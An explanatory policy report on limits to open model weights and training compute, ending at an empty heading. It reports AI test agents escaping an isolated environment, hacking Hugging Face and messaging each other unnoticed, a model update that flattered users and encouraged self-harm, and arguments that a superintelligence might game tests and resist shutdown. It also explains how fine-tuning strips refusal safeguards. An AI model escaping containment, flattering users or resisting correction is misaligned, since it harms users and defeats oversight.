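# Public and Political Support for Limits on Open Model Weights and Large-Scale Computing Power in Response to AI Risk

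## Model weights, computing power and the limits proposed on them

Governments, AI companies and campaigners disagree over whether the law should limit the publication of trained AI models for anyone to download and the computing power that developers use to build the strongest new ones. Most people who want such limits fear a catastrophe. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a dangerous general-purpose model as one that could, for example, help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws across many targets, or escape human control by deceiving people. Opponents argue that the limits would slow research and strengthen a few large companies, and that determined wrongdoers would get round them.

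### What weights are and what publication does

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and some code that combines them with an input. Developers set the weights by training the model. Computers run it on trillions of fragments of text, called tokens, and after each batch adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the answer. After training, the weights contain nearly everything the model can do, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model or train it further.

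GPT-4 and Claude are closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights, and customers use the models through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models "open source", but *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes downloadable weights from full openness, where the developer also publishes the code and training data, and describes many stages between fully closed and fully open.

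Publishing a model's weights lets a hospital or bank run the model on its own machines without sending private data to an AI company, and lets researchers study how it works internally. But the developer can then no longer see what users do with the model or take it back, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral published one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that has no central server to shut off.

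A developer can withdraw a closed model from all its users, but cannot do so once the weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Government restrictions can also lead to a closed model being switched off everywhere, which no order could do to a published model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could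 not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide.

Publication also weakens safeguards. Companies protect closed models partly with separate filters that block dangerous requests, but someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave the filters out. Companies also train models to refuse such requests, but a little more training, known as fine-tuning, can undo this. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples defeated even techniques that researchers had designed to resist it. Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to try, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the worry is about the few who have both.

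*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which opposes restrictions, objects that closed models share the weakness, because researchers carried out the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through its fine-tuning service. This is a fair point about closed models, but a company can screen fine-tuning jobs or withdraw the service, and nobody can do either once someone has downloaded a model's weights and runs them on their own computer.

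Lasting safeguards may still be developed. Casper and colleagues report that leaving hazardous material out of the training data has sharply reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, though one version of the method failed on gpt-oss. Other researchers hope to encrypt weights so that they run only with permission. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), nobody has yet shown that this works at the scale of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

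### Measuring computing power

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed.

For many language models a short formula gives a good estimate. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, writes it as:

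C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Passing a token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

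C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This job would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 15 days if they ran at half their peak speed, the rate the European Commission assumes in one of its examples.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. The two main thresholds so far are 10²⁵ FLOP, in the AI Act, and 10²⁶, in President Biden's order. The AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on the developer. The example model falls below both, at 63% of the European threshold and about 6% of the American one. Training it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would put it above the European threshold. Developers usually increase parameters and data together, though, and increasing each tenfold requires a hundred times the compute.

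The total depends on what one counts. The European Commission includes fine-tuning and the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data, even data it discards. It allows an error of 30%. When a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation, the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the "parent" model. The thresholds also do not cover the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) criticises this gap, because a model that spends longer on each answer can sometimes match one that had far more training.

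### Why campaigners chose these two targets

Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which is easy to copy. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why this helps a regulator. Large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town, so outsiders can find them. A chip's owner can stop others from using it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms supply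 the fast memory that goes with them.

Campaigners know that compute is only a rough measure of danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that calls for a worldwide "pause button", describes compute as an indirect proxy but defends its use as practical, because the number of operations is objective and regulators can act on it early. It also concedes that better algorithms will keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so any fixed threshold will become outdated.

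The case for targeting publication is that a trained model is very hard to trace, because it is a file and a single copy may need only a few dozen chips to run. Before publication, one company holds the file and decides whether to release it. NTIA concluded that restrictions on weights can work best only before a given ability appears in an open model, because afterwards the ability may be impossible to remove.

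### The range of possible limits

People who support "limits" may have very different laws in mind. The table runs from the mildest kind to the strictest.

| Kind of limit | On weights | On computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers tell the government who holds the weights and how they guard them | Developers report large training runs; owners report large computing clusters |
| Testing | Developers or officials check for dangerous abilities before release, or widen access in stages | A planned run above a threshold triggers an audit or risk assessment |
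| Licensing | An agency approves releases, or only vetted users get the weights | Only developers who accept oversight may train above a threshold |
| Caps | The public may use certain models through a company's service but not download them | Hardware restricts how many chips can work together, or a treaty limits chip production |
| Bans | The public gets no access to certain models at all | Nobody may train above a set level |

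NTIA discusses nearly all the listed limits on weights. For computing power, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a licensing scheme that could make access to the newest chips depend on participation. International proposals go further. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight, of which four would require an authority's approval before training and two would cap chip production.

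A pause is a temporary ban on developing more capable AI, usually until developers or governments meet a stated condition. A data-centre moratorium is a temporary ban on building or approving new data centres, whatever their owners plan to run in them.

The level of a threshold can matter more than the kind of limit. A ban on training above 10³⁰ FLOP would restrict nobody for some time, while a reporting requirement starting at 10²² FLOP would cover many small developers.

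### From GPT-2 to the NTIA report

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to withhold model weights. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI released the model in stages to allow time to study risks and benefits before each larger release. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Another partner showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong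 evidence of misuse so far".

The delay probably contributed little to that. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version over five times as large. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that in the following years big companies mostly kept their strongest language models closed, while models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open.

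In February 2023, Meta tried a compromise between open and closed release by offering LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers. Within days, someone posted the full model online. Meta said it would continue its open research despite the leak (Guzman, 2023, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*).

On 6 June 2023 the senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Office of Senator Hawley, 2023). They accepted much of the case for openness, including that outside experts can find and fix flaws and that centralised AI could entrench the dominant companies. But they thought that, for now, companies could control closed models better. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. They asked whether Meta had any policy on when a model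 is too capable to publish. The harms they cited were fraud, malware, harassment and sexual images, rather than the catastrophes that drive today's campaigns. Experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI. The day after the letter, in his office's *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*, Hawley proposed that companies working on generative AI should need a licence.

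By then an open letter had also called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was much milder. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including their security measures, who held the weights and the results of safety tests (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Owners also had to report any data-centre cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days at full speed. These rules did not prohibit any training run or release. LLaMA would have fallen far below the reporting threshold, since by the formula above a model with its 65 billion parameters would need about 250 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶.

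President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of $100 million in training costs, but the governor vetoed it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites that threshold as an alternative to counting operations.

The order had also directed the Commerce Department to study open weights, and the department's NTIA reported in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence on marginal risk (the risk a model adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow), set warning levels in advance, and act if models crossed them. It also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one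 matching it. By November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put that gap at less than a year, which leaves a legislature little time to notice a danger and pass a law.

### Proportionality and salience

Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union use a proportionality test to judge whether a restriction goes too far. In the simplest form of the test, they consider whether the limit reduces the risk, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefits justify the burdens. NTIA set similar conditions. It warned that limits on weights depend heavily on other countries adopting them, asked whether officials could better deal with a risk at a later stage, for instance by controlling dangerous materials, and reserved restrictions for cases where marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits.

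A limit can reduce one harm without affecting another. People make sexual images of children with open models of well under 10 billion parameters, so a rule for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would not prevent this. The same rule might considerably reduce the risk from a future model that could help design a pathogen, if building such a model required a very large training run.

People can support a policy without caring much about it. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Suppose 700 of 1,000 voters tell a pollster they would ban the largest training runs, but only 20 would change their vote over it. A politician who ignores the 700 risks losing few votes. Fifty residents who come to every planning meeting about a data centre may have more influence on their council.

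## The case for halting frontier training and banning superintelligence

The strictest limits are proposed by people who think AI companies may soon build a superintelligence, roughly an AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks, and that it could kill everyone. They want the law to stop the largest training runs and ban superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, has made this case for years, and two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, make it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Congress, the main advocates are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat.

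### The argument

Advocates start from the fact that engineers train a model to score well instead of writing goals into it. Many different goals could lead to the same good scores, so a model may behave well in training while pursuing something nobody intended. Developers can often catch and correct this in a weak model. A superintelligence might recognise a test, behave well until it ended, and then resist correction, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no one can reliably control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods.

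The advocates gained an example in late July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, adds that over 1,000 agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) sent each other tens of thousands of messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic and Meta disclosed smaller break-ins by their own models. But the agents were looking for answers to an assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and they did little damage. These incidents are good evidence that companies cannot reliably contain today's models, but weaker evidence that a future model would try to take over.

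Advocates of a halt think competition prevents a company that fears disaster from stopping on its own, because customers and investors would move to a less cautious rival, which would build the same thing a little later. Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised at some point to halt or pause if their models outran their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. Anthropic's chief executive has since announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company will wait at least six weeks before beginning the main training of its next model. This is a small concession, though, and advocates argue that competition prevents any company from delaying for long.

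Advocates also argue that losing control of a superintelligence would be irreversible. Engineers made aeroplanes safe partly by studying crashes, but an escaped superintelligence could copy itself to other computers and prevent people from shutting it down, so there might be no second attempt. Advocates therefore reject the approach NTIA recommended for open weights, which is to collect evidence and act once models cross a warning level. They conclude that if control is unreliable, restraint is unstable and failure is permanent, governments must stop development before anyone knows exactly where the danger begins.

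People dispute the premise about control most. Amodei holds that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers build AI, and that today's models can teach them a great deal about building it well. Advocates of a halt reply that lessons from models too weak to overpower anyone may not carry over to one that could. Nobody can settle this by experiment without building such a model. The argument for a halt does not depend on certainty, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could still think it far too high to accept.

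### From a six-month pause to a draft treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs refused. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The labs kept training, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, within months.

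Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used it well. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so Amodei compares studying their alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. However, the letter proposed using the six months to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and that work did not depend on having more capable models.

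The institute's shorter statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories ranged from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement set no time limit or compute threshold. It left companies free to train better models short of superintelligence but did not explain how anyone would know where to stop.

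MIRI's draft treaty, published the following month, replaces that judgement with numbers. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members banned:

- any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP;
- any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP.

Training runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would remain legal if monitored. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that might lead to superintelligence by other routes, since better algorithms could make the limits useless.

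These limits are very low. The 10²⁴ FLOP training limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of the one in President Biden's order. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take six times the compute the limit allows. The chip limit would keep a small hidden cluster from reaching 10²⁴ FLOP quickly, since 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about four years.

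Under the same thresholds, the treaty would prevent stronger open models from appearing but would do little about the copies people already have. People could keep running smaller open models on their own machines, and could fine-tune them because ordinary fine-tuning needs far less than 10²³ FLOP. The largest open models may need more than 16 chips, which would put them in monitored facilities. A developer could publish a new model only if its training had stayed under the limit.

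### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill changed between its announcement on 3 September 2026 and its introduction on 23 September. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". A model that equalled people at many kinds of office work might have met the earlier definition but not the later one. Under both versions, an AI also counts as superintelligence if it is capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

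The bill has four main parts:

- **Ban.** Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence. Nor may anyone develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.
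- **Pause.** Work on "advanced" AI stops at once. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that this covers systems whose training uses 10²⁵ operations or more, the same level as the European threshold. The pause ends when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has a full staff and has set clear rules.
- **Approval.** After the pause, companies need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They must submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.
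- **Penalties.** Individuals face up to 20 years in prison. Companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

A ban on possession could affect open-weight models more than closed ones, though Sanders and Casar do not mention open weights in their summary. If an open-weight model had one of the six characteristics, both the developer and everyone who had downloaded it could be breaking the law. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which it could not do for copies on thousands of private computers. If the final text kept the earlier wording about systems that someone could "easily" modify, a developer could not rely on safety training that a little fine-tuning removes.

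The sponsors would also have the department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that is built. This fits awkwardly with their argument, since officials could safely destroy a system only if it were still under control. The ban on precursors fits their argument better, because it would apply before control was lost.

The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British legislators have a bill with the same aim.

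### Warnings from inside the companies

Between the announcement and the introduction of the bill, several people who build AI said publicly that it might kill everyone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives, and he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the decade at 10%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, supported him the next day. Hubinger put the chance above 10% and acknowledged that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. These details come from Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a newsletter article hostile to the warnings.

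Some employees went further and endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

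Nobody calculated the 10% figures from data, and a few outspoken employees may not represent their colleagues. But Hubinger's job includes making a plan, so his admission that there was none is firsthand evidence rather than a forecast. It supports the advocates' claim that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence.

Amodei published his first essay days later. He gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

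1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

In the second essay, in November, he outlined a law that would include risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

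Other chief executives agreed with at least part of this. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and would also admit outside evaluators. Musk replied "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not satisfy those who want a halt, because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, before any release.

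Critics suspect AI companies of self-interest. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some read Amodei's essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's planned share sale. Malone News compares AI companies to the big Chicago meatpackers, who supported federal inspection in 1906 while smaller competitors struggled with the cost. The comparison fits audits and charters, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It fits a halt less well, because the companies with the biggest training runs would have to cancel the most, although a halt might also protect their lead over newcomers.

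### A ban, a pause and a slowdown

Newspapers and politicians often treat these demands as one, but someone can easily support one and oppose another.

The Act's prohibition on superintelligence is permanent, with no end date and no condition that would lift it. How much a pause achieves depends on the condition for ending it. The Act's pause could end once a department had staff and rules, even if nobody had learned to control a superintelligence. The "prohibition" in the 2025 statement would end with scientific agreement and public support, so it is a pause with a very demanding condition. MIRI's treaty is similarly meant to last until development can proceed safely. A slowdown lets training continue. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in his second essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

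Some responses to the Sanders-Casar bill cannot be counted simply as for or against "stopping AI". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) because its ban is permanent and applies to one country, but he thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. He was content with Sanders's own post about the bill, which asked only for a global pause. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

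### Whether the definitions are too vague

Reason's article argues that nobody could tell what the bill forbids. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, which might describe almost any improvement. It uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it. One of the six characteristics is the ability to "greatly accelerate" AI research, and people could argue for years over what "greatly" means. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. It is unclear whether that speedup would count. The vagueness matters more because the bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair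 notice of what it prohibits.

Reason also objects that the bill is too broad. The sponsors say that current models can automate research and hack into computers, so by their account the bill would outlaw models already in use. They might accept this. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI but would "immediately halt" certain dangerous capabilities. If existing models have those capabilities, forbidding them is the purpose of the law, which may be a bad idea but would not make the law unclear.

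Advocates can answer the charge of vagueness by relying on compute. A company can estimate before a training run starts whether it will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission already requires such estimates. For this reason, MIRI's treaty relies mainly on numerical limits. But a numerical limit catches harmless models and misses dangerous ones trained with less compute. The Act's pause is therefore much easier to enforce than its ban. Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, but that bill would need the definition that the present one lacks.

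### Whether stopping alone would hand China the lead

Casar acknowledges that people in the technology industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Amodei's objection is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would combine a slowdown with restrictions on advanced chip sales to China and measures against the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models. The American lead is small enough to make the worry reasonable. In late 2025 the best open models, many of them Chinese, were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and creating a government department and writing its rules could easily take longer than that.

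Advocates reply that winning the race is worthless if the winner cannot control what it has built. How far this answers the objection depends on three probabilities. Suppose the United States will build a superintelligence first if it carries on. Let *a* be the chance that the American system causes a catastrophe, *c* the chance that a Chinese one does, and *q* the chance that China builds one if America stops. Stopping alone then reduces the risk when:

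*q* × *c* < *a*

If nobody can control a superintelligence, *a* and *c* are both close to 1, and stopping helps unless China is almost certain to go ahead. If, to take hypothetical figures, American developers would fail to control it 10% of the time and Chinese developers 50%, stopping helps only when the chance that China goes ahead is below 20%. People who also count Chinese dominance as a catastrophe, even if the AI works as intended, will put *c* higher and find stopping alone harder to justify. Much of the disagreement about China is therefore about whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

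The two sides also disagree about how an American halt would affect China's choice. It might slow Chinese developers, who learn from American models, and make an agreement easier to reach by showing that the United States is serious. It might also give China a chance to overtake the United States and leave American negotiators with less to offer. Neither government has shown much interest so far. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

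Several chief executives have said they would accept joint restraint. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and in February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. MIRI's treaty would meet that condition if inspectors could verify compliance, because it would bind both the United States and China. The Act would direct American officials to seek such an agreement, but its pause would begin immediately, whether or not China agreed.

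## The case for government testing before release

Several members of Congress want a milder measure than a halt. Their law would let AI companies keep training stronger models, but outsiders would test the strongest ones for dangerous abilities, and the government could block any that were too dangerous. Companies could sell or publish the rest.

In its pure form, this position treats open and closed models alike. A developer could publish the weights of a model that passed, but could not release one that failed, even as a closed service. In July 2026 Amodei said Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights, though the company did not sign an industry letter supporting them.

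### Why supporters want tests before release

Supporters argue that the law should depend on what a model can do. Compute thresholds and bans on publishing weights apply to harmless models as well as dangerous ones, whereas a good test could distinguish between them.

Supporters of government testing want outsiders involved because a company has reasons to pass its own model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, blames the profit motive and a "collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Advocates of a halt make the same argument about competition, but Schiff would bind every company to common safeguards while development continues.

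Testing matters more for open weights because nobody can recall them. Let *d* be the chance that a new model is dangerous, *s* the chance that a test reveals it, *H* the harm the model would do if released, and *K* the benefits people lose while they wait for the result. Testing is worthwhile when:

*d* × *s* × *H* > *K*

If one model in 100 is dangerous and testing catches half of those, testing is worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous model is more than 200 times the cost of delaying a release. A company can limit the harm from a closed model by withdrawing it once somebody notices the problem. If the weights are published, the harm can continue for as long as people keep copies, so testing may be worth the delay even when dangerous models are rare and the tests are mediocre.

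Withdrawing a closed model does not undo the harm, though, if someone has already used it to design a pathogen. Some models may also be dangerous before release, when only the company's own staff are using them, so some of the bills cover internal use too.

A fair test may give different results for open and closed versions of the same model. Testers can reasonably leave the company's filters on when they test a closed model, because users cannot remove them. With an open model, they should assume that somebody will remove the filters and fine-tune away the refusals, and should try this before release. A model that is able to explain how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuses to do so might therefore pass if it is offered as a closed service but fail if its weights are to be released.

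### How events strengthened the case

The idea of government testing predates this year's incidents. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal, the senators who had written to Meta about LLaMA, proposed mandatory Department of Energy testing for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In 2026 the government began intervening in releases without such a law.

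President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the export controls of 12 June kept Anthropic's two most advanced models unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

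These interventions gave both supporters and opponents of regulation a reason to want a statute. Officials had shown they could block a model, but no law set out what a company had to prove to have the block lifted. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the existing arrangements "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

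The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents spurred legislators in both parties to propose bills, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The break-in also exposed a weakness in the case for government testing, because a test just before public release would have come too late to prevent it.

Trump still prefers voluntary commitments. He called an agreement with the companies on safety principles "morally binding", and the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Some states have passed compulsory rules, but none of the federal bills had become law by late November, as Tam notes in *United States*, a guide for AI companies.

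### How the proposals differ

In July Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In November Trahan released a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. That month Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act, followed by a discussion draft. Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same name. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act at about the time the House discussion draft came out.

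Two other proposals work differently. One, the AI Kill Switch Act from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, deals with shutting down systems already in use. The other is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately until Politico published it in October.

The FRONTIER Act's July text directly mentions the release of weights. For the other four proposals, the table's last column shows how their general rules would apply to a developer that publishes weights.

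| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests | Who can block a model | Developer that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for the largest | Private assessors with a federal licence | Commerce Secretary | Must publish a risk report no later than the release |
| SAFE AI Act, Beyer draft | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Must first meet federal safety standards |
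| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Independent organisations | A Commerce regulator, by refusing approval | Must first get approval |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earn at least $500 million a year | Nobody; companies report incidents | Homeland Security Department | Is often exempt, and could not comply if covered |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | A federal court, at the department's request | Needs no approval, but a court could forbid publication |

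*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the Beyer draft as the strongest. The draft would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before release. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research. This brings it close to the "speed limits" Amodei has proposed.

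The revised FRONTIER Act would keep private assessors and the power to block models but set no binding federal safety standards. The biggest change is to the July version's limits on state law, which would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers, such as audits and incident reports. The revision would let states keep stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and neither the Beyer draft nor the MONITOR Act would override stronger state laws.

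In September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but their draft would have overridden state laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed that independent auditors check whether a developer meets federal safeguards before it releases a model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

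### What happens if officials do nothing

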